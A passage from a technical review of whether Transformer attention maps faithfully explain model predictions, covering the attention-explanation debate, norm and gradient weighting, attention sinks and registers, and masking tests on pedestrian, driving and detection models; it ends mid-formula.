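Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assume that a model's explanations should be similar when its inputs and outputs are similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason the same way. The second assumption is doubtful. If cars in a dataset usually slow down when a pedestrian looks at them, one model could rely on speed and another on gaze and still make the same predictions, so their faithful explanations would differ. Likewise,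 an adversary with different attention might work differently from the original model, and both attention maps could be accurate. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this problem because their tasks show independently that the models still used the forbidden words.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. This fits the results better than a single verdict on whether attention is faithful, because attention in the Diabetes model mattered much more when the model detected signs of the disease than when it didn't.

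*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, also found that the answer depends on the task. It describes experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which changing the attention weights had little effect on performance when a recurrent model classified a single text. Performance fell much more in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention. Pedestrian Transformers are built on self-attention, so their predictions may be more sensitive to the weights than those of Jain and Wallace's LSTMs. But even a weight that affects the output may not identify which part of the video mattered.

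The survey also casts doubt on a common remedy, making attention sparse so that only a few inputs get any weight. It cites work by Meister and colleagues in which sparser attention agreed less well with other measures of importance. The pedestrian model ADAPT uses sparse attention partly for interpretability, so its attention maps need testing as much as those of other models.

Researchers have not settled the question since the survey. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that nobody can guarantee that attention explains a model's predictions regardless of the task. Lopardo and colleagues found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives non-uniqueness as the main mathematical objection to attention maps.

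However, requiring a unique explanation may be asking too much of any method. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found many parts of it that could do the whole task alone, and several incompatible algorithms that passed a strict causal test perfectly. If a network this simple has no unique explanation, finding two attention maps for a film review is weak evidence against attention in particular.

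*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more useful standard: comparing an explanation with what the same method produces for a network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. For ViViT, the video Transformer from the pedestrian study, the comparison would require drawing rollout maps from an untrained copy. If those maps also highlighted the head and legs, the pattern would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

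### Testing attention heads by removing them

Attention can also stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use it, the forbidden word in the instruction got 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over many heads, so they may hide differences in a few. But they support the paper's description of attention as showing where information is routed, not whether the model uses it.

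*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) argues that researchers should use attention maps to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the model. The basic method is to set one head's output to zero and measure how much performance falls. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset is less likely to put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers can also increase or reduce a head's contribution. In one example the paper describes, suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%.

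Removing a head gives better causal evidence than an attention map, though critics of the 2019 experiments could object to it too. Bibal and colleagues cite Ju and colleagues, who argue that manipulating attention weights is meaningless because the result is no longer a trained model. That seems too strong, since changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is a standard way to find out what the part does, as long as the result isn't mistaken for normal behaviour. Grimsley and colleagues, whom the survey also discusses, make the narrower argument that the effect of attention can't be isolated from the effects of the model's other parts. Removing a head removes the values it passes on as well as its weights, so the test measures the importance of the whole head, not of the weights shown on a map.

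Redundancy makes the results harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng warn that other heads may take over when one is removed, so a head that normally matters can look unimportant. One head may also serve several functions. The box-only pedestrian Transformer has only 32 heads, so it can be tested thoroughly. Removing each head in turn takes 32 runs over the test set, and removing each pair takes 496. Such searches are impractical for larger models.

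Head removal can also show that the third head in the second layer matters, but not whether the model relied on the pedestrian's legs or the road. To find that out, an engineer would still have to change the video. Cross-attention between inputs such as images and speed further complicates head removal, because removing a head in the image branch also changes what later layers receive. Kadem and Zheng say that researchers have barely studied head removal in models of this kind.

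## Why can a heavily attended input have little effect?

An input's effect on a prediction depends on more than its attention weight. The weight multiplies a value vector that may have a very small magnitude, and the model combines the result with information from other paths through the network. The attended token may also hold information from a different part of the input. And because the weights must sum to 1, some tokens must receive attention even when none is useful.

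### Weights multiply vectors of different lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors. For token *i*, the output is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. The function *f* makes token *j*'s value vector and then applies the linear map that fits the head's result back into the model. The size of token *j*'s contribution is the weight times the length, or norm, of this vector:

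$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Take three frames with attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and suppose that their vectors differ in length:

| Frame | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

In an attention map, the first frame would be the brightest, although it contributes the least. Kobayashi and colleagues propose displaying the contributions instead of the weights. This norm weighting uses only numbers the model already computes.

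Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, and in one head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The effect was strongest for the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in BERT's input. Earlier research had found that this token gets very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution stays small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

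In BERT, rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight hardly depended on its frequency (0.06). An attention map could therefore show "the" and a rare noun as equally bright even though the noun contributed more.

Translation offers a test with a known answer, because people can mark which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer of a translation model, choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, while choosing the word with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice between attention weight and contribution.

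In one of the tricks that Pruthi and colleagues found, tiny attention weights concealed a model's use of certain words, whose vectors were very long. Norm weighting would have exposed this, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has no effect on the prediction if the later layers don't respond to its direction.

### Information that bypasses attention

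Suppose a residual connection carries forward a token's old vector, which has length 10, and attention adds a vector of length 1. Even if all the attention goes to a single other token, that token supplies only 1/11, or about 9%, of the two lengths combined, whereas rollout would assign it half.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) replaces rollout's fixed, equal split with a measured one. It extends norm weighting to compare how much of each token's output comes from the token itself with how much comes from other tokens, accounting for the normalization step that rescales the result. The study applied this method to 32 language models, including 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. Measuring the split in a pedestrian model would show whether an equal split is reasonable there.

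The feed-forward networks that follow attention can change how much each input contributes, even though they process each token separately. They are nonlinear and can strengthen some of the information in a token while suppressing the rest. If attention has brought a pedestrian's pose and the car's speed into one token, the feed-forward network could remove most of the information about the pose, but the attention weight on the pose would look just as large on a map. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends norm weighting to this step and finds that feed-forward networks change how much each input contributes in language models.

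### Deeper tokens are mixtures

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much BERT's layers mix information from different tokens. The study used gradients to estimate each input token's share in the vector at every position. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so each token's share would be 1.7% if all contributed equally.

The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the first three layers, the position's own word was always the largest single contributor, but in the last two, another word contributed more at 30% of positions.

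Mixing didn't erase the original words, though. A simple linear map could still identify the right word for 93% of the tokens in the last layer. Most of the added information also came from nearby words. If image models mixed only neighbouring patches, their attention maps would be blurred but roughly in the right place. The background patches described below are a more serious problem because they can hold information about the whole image.

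### Different weights can give the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that left a prediction unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights exist for any sufficiently long input to a Transformer. The proof has four steps:

1. Stack the transformed value vectors of the *n* tokens as the rows of a matrix *T*. If *a* is one token's row of attention weights, the head's output for that token is *aT*.
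2. A head makes each value vector from only *d* numbers, so at most *d* rows of *T* can be independent. If *n* is larger than *d*, there is a nonzero row *ã* for which *ãT* = 0. Adding *ã* to the weights changes them but not the output. All rows with this property form the null space of *T*.
3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of *ã* must sum to 0. This adds one condition and leaves at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent ways to change the weights.
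4. No weight may be negative. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough multiple of *ã* meets this condition too.

For example, if the value vectors for the three frames are the single numbers 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0, weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an output of about 0.65. Weights of 0.393, 0 and 0.607 give the same output. The second frame makes the largest contribution with the first set of weights and none with the second, but both sets have the same effect on everything after this head.

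In BERT, *d* is 64, so the proof applies to texts of more than 65 tokens. In an image model with 196 patches, a classification token and heads of the same size, each head would have at least 132 independent ways to change its weights without changing its output. The proof doesn't apply to the box-only pedestrian Transformer, because its 8 heads divide a vector of 128 numbers into 16 per head and its input has only 16 frames. Near-identical frames could still make many of its weights interchangeable.

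*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof treats the weights as free to take any value, when a model must compute them from queries and keys. In its analysis, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the number of dimensions in the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to the 2019 experiments. These objections are a good reason not to claim that a trained model could easily have used other weights. But the attention map is still an unreliable explanation, because any part of the weights that lies in the null space has no effect on the output, however the model computed it.

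Brunner and colleagues therefore suggest removing that part and displaying only the remainder, which they call effective attention:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\text{Projection}_{\text{null space of }T}(A)$$

For BERT inputs of up to 64 tokens, effective attention is the same as raw attention. The two differ more as inputs get longer. In effective attention, the peak at the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappears, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. However, some effective weights can be negative, so they are not shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights still form a probability distribution. Neither version shows how much the remaining weights matter to the prediction.

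### Inputs that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a large one cannot show whether an input supported the prediction or opposed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input that an explanation ranked highest and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

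$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^{*})_{\hat y}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer and *x*\* is the removed input. If an explanation gives *x*\* a positive score, removing it should lower the confidence, so Δ*C* should be positive. If the confidence rises instead, this counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input.

These are the shares of violations for two text datasets, Yelp reviews and AG News, and for VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. The gradients are taken with respect to the attention weights:

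| Score for each input | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On the image questions, removing the most attended region made the model more confident 40% of the time. If the direction of the effect were random, the figure would be 50%.

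Some of these violations probably involve inputs that have little effect on the prediction. The test counts only the direction of a change, and a tiny change can go either way by chance. The second row supports this explanation, because using the size of the gradient halves the violations on Yelp even though it contains no information about direction. Presumably it ranks inputs with a real effect higher. Weak effects cannot account for all the violations, however, because Liu and colleagues also found them in cases where attention ranked the importance of the regions well.

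Norm weighting doesn't solve this problem, because vector lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. It did about as badly as raw attention in the tests by Liu and colleagues. This error could reverse an engineer's conclusion about a pedestrian predictor. A model might predict a crossing because of the person's movement, even though a fast-approaching car lowers the probability. If the car's speed got the most attention, the attention map would make it look like the reason for the prediction.

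### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a disproportionate amount of attention although they carry little information. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of attention heads. A common explanation is that softmax makes the weights in every head sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. If one token has a value vector close to zero, a head can put nearly all its attention on that token and add almost nothing to the result.

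A token may receive heavy attention for reasons unrelated to its content. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied a small language model. Later tokens gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Erasing the first token's content left this figure unchanged, but giving it the second token's position signal reduced the figure to 2%. They traced this attention sink to an interaction between the position signal, the first feed-forward network and the way the model computes queries and keys. Other architectures lack some of these components and still have sinks, so sinks have no single cause, and a remedy for one model may not work for another.

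Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that bright spots on image models' attention maps often fell on plain background. The tokens there had output vectors about ten times as long as usual. They made up roughly 2% of all tokens and came from patches that looked much like their neighbours.

The researchers then tested what information these tokens held in DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. They trained simple linear models to recover different facts from a single token:

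| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Classify the image, aircraft dataset (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Classify the image, car dataset (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store other information. An attention map may therefore highlight a patch of sky because its token contains information about an aircraft elsewhere in the image.

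To fix this, they trained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. With four registers, DINOv2's accuracy on the ImageNet image collection rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. On a test of finding objects without labels, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but the score of another model, OpenCLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

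*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and shows that engineers can add registers to a trained model without retraining it. But registers may not function exactly like the patches they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links registers more closely to high-level concepts, and high-norm patches more closely to structure and texture.

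### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that matter

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that sinks that look the same on an attention map can have different effects. In DINOv2, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. A head that attends to one of these null sinks adds almost nothing. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which the researchers call broadcasting.

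They confirmed the difference by setting the sinks' value vectors to zero, which had little effect on the model's final representation of the image for null sinks but changed it substantially for broadcasting sinks. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. At least in the heads they tested, the sink seems to broadcast largely the same thing for every image. A broadcasting sink can therefore affect the output without containing much information about the scene, which limits how far the storage explanation applies.

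In these experiments, both kinds of sink remained after registers were added, but they mostly moved from image patches to the registers. This makes an attention map look cleaner, even though the model still performs the same kinds of computation.

Removing sinks can also change an attention map with little effect on the answers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. In those that use full attention, removing a sink in the image shifted its attention to a sink in the text, not to the object being asked about, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

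In a case closer to driving, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) mapped a robot controller's attention over its three cameras to understand why the controller failed. The attention collected on image cells without useful content. The cause was in the image encoder the controller was built from, whose position signals were abnormally large in a few cells. One had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. With registers and artificial sinks added, the attention in one example followed the bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. The new map is more plausible, but only a perturbation test could show whether it is also more faithful.

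### Two explanations for the highlighted sky

Some of ViViT's wide-crop maps highlighted the sky, buildings or the car itself, so Achaji and colleagues suspected that the model relied on irrelevant features. If so, the maps revealed a shortcut, a pattern that helps on PIE but has nothing to do with what the pedestrian is doing. For example, more sky may be visible at open intersections, where people often cross.

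The attention maps may instead show an artefact. Smooth patches tended to collect attention in the models that Darcet and colleagues studied, and clear sky and a car's bonnet are both smooth. Attention rollout would count this attention in full even if the patches' value vectors were close to zero.

Some details make the artefact explanation less certain. The high-norm patches in DINOv2 appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, although they also appeared in smaller models trained by other methods. Achaji and colleagues don't report ViViT's size or the lengths of its vectors. The maps also highlighted buildings, which are rarely uniform. The padding around the pedestrian in the tight crops should have been an ideal place for a sink, but the published maps for correct predictions highlight the head and legs.

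*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that background patches in image classifiers take on information about the main object from the start of training, much earlier than high-norm patches appeared in DINOv2's training. It attributes this to training with one label per image and to attention that can reach any patch. ViViT was likewise trained with one label per clip, so its sky tokens could have contained information about the pedestrian.

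Two tests would help to distinguish these explanations. One is to replace the sky in the video, preferably with sky from another PIE clip rather than plain grey. The other is to keep the video unchanged and set the value vectors of the sky tokens to zero. Blocking attention to those tokens would be a worse test, because it forces the heads to attend to something else. Fesser and colleagues found that blocking attention to a sink disrupted the model even when the sink contributed nothing.

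| New sky in the video | Sky tokens' values set to zero | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | Prediction changes | The model used the sky as a shortcut |
| Little change | Little change | The sky was a null sink, or the model had the same information from elsewhere |
| Little change | Prediction changes | The sky tokens stored information from other patches or broadcast a fixed vector |

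Measuring vector lengths would be a useful addition, as long as the threshold for outliers is not arbitrary. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model, so every model has outliers by definition. Darcet and colleagues had a better reason for their cutoff in DINOv2, where the lengths formed two clearly separate groups.

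### Weighting attention by gradients

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient deals with several of these problems at once. If *g* is the direction in which a change to the head's output would raise the model's score most quickly, the gradient for the weight αⱼ is the dot product of *g* and *f*(*x*ⱼ). The product is then

$$\alpha_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_j}=g\cdot\bigl(\alpha_j f(x_j)\bigr)$$

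where *s* is the score. This takes the contribution from norm weighting and keeps only the part that affects the score, with its sign. A null sink gets a value near zero because its vector is short.

Suppose that the gradients of the crossing score for the three frames are 0.1, −1.5 and 0.8:

| Frame | Attention weight | Norm-weighted | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
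| 2 | 0.245 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The second frame matters most, and it counts against crossing. Methods that draw heat maps this way usually keep only the positive values, so the second frame would be dark on a map for "will cross" and the only bright frame on a map for "will not cross". Engineers need both maps to see which frames count for crossing and which count against it.

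*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* builds this idea into rollout. For each layer, it calculates

$$\bar A=I+\text{mean over heads of }(\nabla A\odot R)^{+}$$

and multiplies the results across layers. Here ∇*A* contains the gradients of the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. *R* contains relevance scores, which come from passing the model's output score back through the network and dividing it among the parts of each layer. Rollout uses the plain average of *A* in place of the term in brackets.

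The method did better than the alternatives in perturbation tests on ImageNet. The figures are the classifier's average accuracy, in percent, as the researchers masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels:

| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Gradients and relevance | 17.0 | 54.2 |

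The improvement over rollout is modest, at 3 points on one test and 1 on the other. The comparison doesn't include masking in random order, so it is hard to judge how good any of these maps are in absolute terms. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the method needs access to the model's internals and careful bookkeeping through every component.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the approach to cross-attention. This version replaces the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

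$$\bar A=\text{mean over heads of }(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}$$

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* describes a method that keeps separate maps for attention within one type of input and between types, and updates them layer by layer. The maps between types start with only zeros. In a pedestrian model that combines images with vehicle speed, they could show how much the image tokens drew on the speed readings.

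Gradient weighting still has weaknesses. A gradient describes a very small change, but removing an input is a large one. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as models got deeper, and that the violation rate for attention times gradient was 14 percentage points higher in Transformers than in simpler attention models. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trained a small network to turn BERT's attention into word scores that match the words people chose. This makes the explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

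Multiplying attention by the gradient also doesn't show where a token's information came from. If the token for a patch of sky holds information about the pedestrian, it has a real effect on the prediction and will be bright on a gradient-weighted map too. The engineer would still have to change the sky in the video to find out whether the sky itself mattered.

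## Do attention maps pass tests on driving and medical models?

Attention maps pass some tests and fail others, depending on the model and the comparison. In an object detector, attention located the important parts of the input better than Grad-CAM. In a Vision Transformer that chooses driving actions, raw attention did worse than five methods that correct it. In a motion planner, attention nearly always found the one vehicle that mattered on a simple road, but in scenes with two relevant objects, it missed about half of them.

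### Attention in an object detector

In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (2026), Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues tested a Transformer that locates vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around a car. Its input comes from six cameras and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The model turns a top-down view of the LiDAR scan into a 180 by 180 grid of tokens and each camera image into a 40 by 100 grid, for a total of 56,400 tokens. A separate set of tokens, called object queries, gathers information from these sensor tokens by cross-attention. Each query can then become one detected object.

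To draw a map, the researchers kept the queries that led to confident detections and averaged their attention weights over all 6 layers and 8 heads. A sensor token's brightness is its highest averaged weight across these queries. They then masked the input in the order of the map, deleting the LiDAR points in a grid cell or filling camera pixels with the image's average colour, and measured how well the model still detected objects. They used nuScenes, a public driving dataset with a detection score from 0 to 1, on which the model scored about 0.73 with intact data.

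Each result is the area under the curve of this score as masking rises from 0% to 100%. Dividing the area by 100 gives the average score over all levels of masking.

| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Attention, last layer | 11.21 | 64.61 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.89 | 65.52 |
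| Attention, average over layers | 12.22 | 65.65 |

When the researchers masked the most attended regions first, the average score fell to 0.12, compared with 0.17 for Grad-CAM and 0.52 for random masking. When they masked the least attended regions first, it stayed at 0.66, close to the 0.73 for intact data. Last-layer attention did best in one test and worst of the three attention maps in the other, but these differences are small compared with attention's lead over Grad-CAM.

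A masking test is easier to pass on detection, though. Deleting a car's pixels and LiDAR points leaves no car to detect, so any map that outlines the objects should do well. A map drawn from the detected boxes without using attention would have been a useful comparison. The attention map also pools all the detections in a scene, so the test can't show whether attention explains any one of them, such as why the model mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian.

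Beemelmanns and colleagues installed a version of the model in a research vehicle, where a dashboard display shows the attention maps over the scene as the car drives. They chose attention because Grad-CAM needs an extra backward pass and other methods need many forward passes. The detector takes an average of 24.4 milliseconds per scan on the vehicle's graphics card.

The vehicle's model uses only LiDAR, with a coarser grid, and the researchers fine-tuned it on their own data. They report masking tests for the nuScenes model but not for this one. The display can also show each sensor's share of the attention, but the tests don't support that number either, because the researchers masked the same fraction of every camera image and of the LiDAR grid. That checks the ranking of regions within a sensor but not the balance between sensors.

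### Attention in a model that chooses driving actions

Zhu, Wulff and colleagues got a much worse result for last-layer attention in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024). Their model takes one image from a car's camera and predicts which of four actions are possible: moving forward, slowing down, turning left and turning right. They trained a 12-layer Vision Transformer on unlabelled street images, then trained its final layer on BDD-OIA, a set of 22,000 labelled images of crowded scenes. The model predicted 74.6% of the labels correctly.

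They also proposed a corrected attention map, Smooth Noise Norm Attention (SNNA). It combines several remedies for the weaknesses of raw attention:

1. In every layer, multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to.
2. Multiply the result by the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to that weight, replace negative values with zero, and average over the heads.
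3. Combine the layers as in rollout.
4. Make five copies of the image with random noise added, calculate the gradient for the last layer's attention in each copy, and multiply the map by the average of the five.
5. Draw the classification token's row as a heat map.

In symbols, with *G* for the averaged gradient from step 4,

$$R=(\bar A^{1}\bar A^{2}\cdots\bar A^{12})\odot G,\qquad \bar A^{l}=I+\text{mean over heads of }\bigl(A^{l}\lVert v^{l}\rVert\odot\nabla A^{l}\bigr)^{+}$$

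The averaging in step 4 is meant to remove scattered bright spots. A gradient can change sharply when a few pixels change, and these jumps tend to cancel out when averaged over several noisy copies.

Zhu and colleagues compared SNNA with five other maps on 1,000 test images. They masked up to 20% of each image, starting with the parts each map scored as most important. They used three kinds of masking: filling patches with the image's average colour, replacing patch tokens with zeros, and setting the attention to those patches to zero. The figures are the model's percentage accuracies summed over the masking levels, so a lower figure indicates a better map.

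| Map | Pixels masked | Tokens masked | Attention masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 672.95 | 680.97 | 711.05 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 669.80 | 666.00 | 672.55 |
| Attention × value vectors, last layer | 661.15 | 658.38 | 652.80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 654.52 | 652.55 | 653.22 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout × integrated gradients | 651.65 | 653.10 | 656.40 |
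| SNNA | 644.45 | 643.02 | 649.67 |

(Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one.)

Raw attention came last under all three kinds of masking, and SNNA came first. The sums are consistent with ten levels of masking. If so, average accuracy under pixel masking was about 67% for raw attention and 64% for SNNA, down from about 75% on intact images. This modest gap widened when the researchers cut off attention to the chosen patches. Average accuracy was then about 71% without the patches that raw attention ranked highest, but only 65% without those SNNA ranked highest.

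The comparison has no random baseline, so it can't show whether raw attention did better than chance. It also can't show which part of SNNA helps, because SNNA adds both the vector lengths and noise averaging to gradient-weighted rollout, and the researchers didn't test these separately. There is little theoretical reason to add the lengths, because the gradients already reflect them.

Zhu and colleagues also praise SNNA's maps as clear and free of noise. In their example, raw attention highlighted flower beds and a distant traffic sign, while SNNA's map was sparser. But they acknowledge that people prefer explanations that match their expectations, and that nobody has labelled which highlighted pixels are noise. If the model did respond to the flower beds, a cleaner map that left them out would be less faithful.

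### Why the two results differ

The studies contradict each other less than their rankings suggest, because they compared attention with different alternatives. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM and random masking, while Zhu and colleagues compared it with improved versions of attention. Raw attention could outperform Grad-CAM but do worse than a gradient-based attention map on the same model, as it did in the ImageNet masking tests.

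The type of attention probably matters too. In the detector, the object queries in every layer attend to the same sensor tokens, which come from separate camera and LiDAR encoders. The layers don't mix these tokens any further, so a large weight in the sixth layer still corresponds to a particular part of the scene. In the Vision Transformer, self-attention has already mixed the patches by the twelfth layer. This would explain why last-layer attention was nearly as good as the average in the detector but came last in the Vision Transformer.

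The tasks also differ. An object query gathers evidence from one place, whereas the choice of an action may depend on a traffic light, a pedestrian and a gap in the traffic together. Raw attention also gives a single map for all four actions, while the gradient-based methods produce one for each.

The masking method is a less likely explanation. Both studies filled camera pixels with the average colour, and raw attention came last in the Vision Transformer whichever masking method Zhu and colleagues used. But Zhu and colleagues stopped masking at 20%, while Beemelmanns and colleagues masked everything, so the latter test gives more weight to how a map ranks the rest of the scene. Testing the same set of maps on both models would show how much each of these differences matters.

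ViViT, the video model whose attention maps puzzlingly highlight sky and road, is more like the Vision Transformer than like the detector. It uses self-attention throughout and makes one prediction for the whole clip. The detector's good results are therefore weak evidence that ViViT's maps can be trusted.

### Masking what a steering model attends to

Researchers were testing attention in driving models before the debate about language models began. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) trained a network to steer from video. A convolutional network divided each frame into 200 positions, an attention layer weighted them, and an LSTM predicted how sharply to turn. The steering was about as accurate with attention as without it.

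To check the maps, they drew 500 random points, more of them where attention was high, and grouped the points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time in the video and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. In one dataset 62% of the blobs were spurious, and in another 58%, meaning that masking them had no significant effect.

Kim and Canny gave a sensible reason for this. An attention layer has to pass on everything that might matter, such as trees in places where road signs often stand, and later layers select what to use. On this view, a bright region is only a candidate for an explanation. They used masking to test the regions that attention highlighted, deleted the spurious ones, and displayed the rest.

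Their percentages may be too high, because masking one blob at a time misses redundant evidence, such as left and right lane markings that are each enough to steer by.

Attention was less useful even as a first filter in a later study. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding a standard attention layer to the driving planner ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that didn't make the planner easier to interpret.

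### PlanT and the vehicle that matters most

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) reported one of the best-known results in favour of attention. PlanT is a Transformer that plans a car's path in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its input has one token for each nearby vehicle and each of the next segments of the route, rather than images. The researchers added up the classification token's attention to each vehicle over all layers and heads, and treated the vehicle with the highest total as the most relevant.

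To test whether attention had found the vehicle that mattered, the researchers gave control of the car to the rule-based program that PlanT had learned to imitate and hid every vehicle except the one with the highest attention ranking. If the ranking was right, the program should still drive safely. Its driving score was 96.8% of its score with all vehicles visible, compared with 29.1% when only the nearest vehicle was visible. The researchers also built PlanCNN, a convolutional planner, and ranked its vehicles by how much removing each one changed the planned path. With only the top vehicle from that ranking visible, the program's score was 82.8%.

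The test by Renz and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that PlanT is more explainable than convolutional planners, because PlanT wasn't driving. The score shows that PlanT's attention picks out a vehicle a good driver should watch, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on that vehicle. The comparison also changes both the model and the explanation method. Also ranking vehicles by how much removing each one changed PlanT's plan would have shown whether its attention matched what its plans depended on.

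Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran this missing test on the newer PlanT 2.0. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in the planned speed and path. They scored the relevance of object *o* as

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

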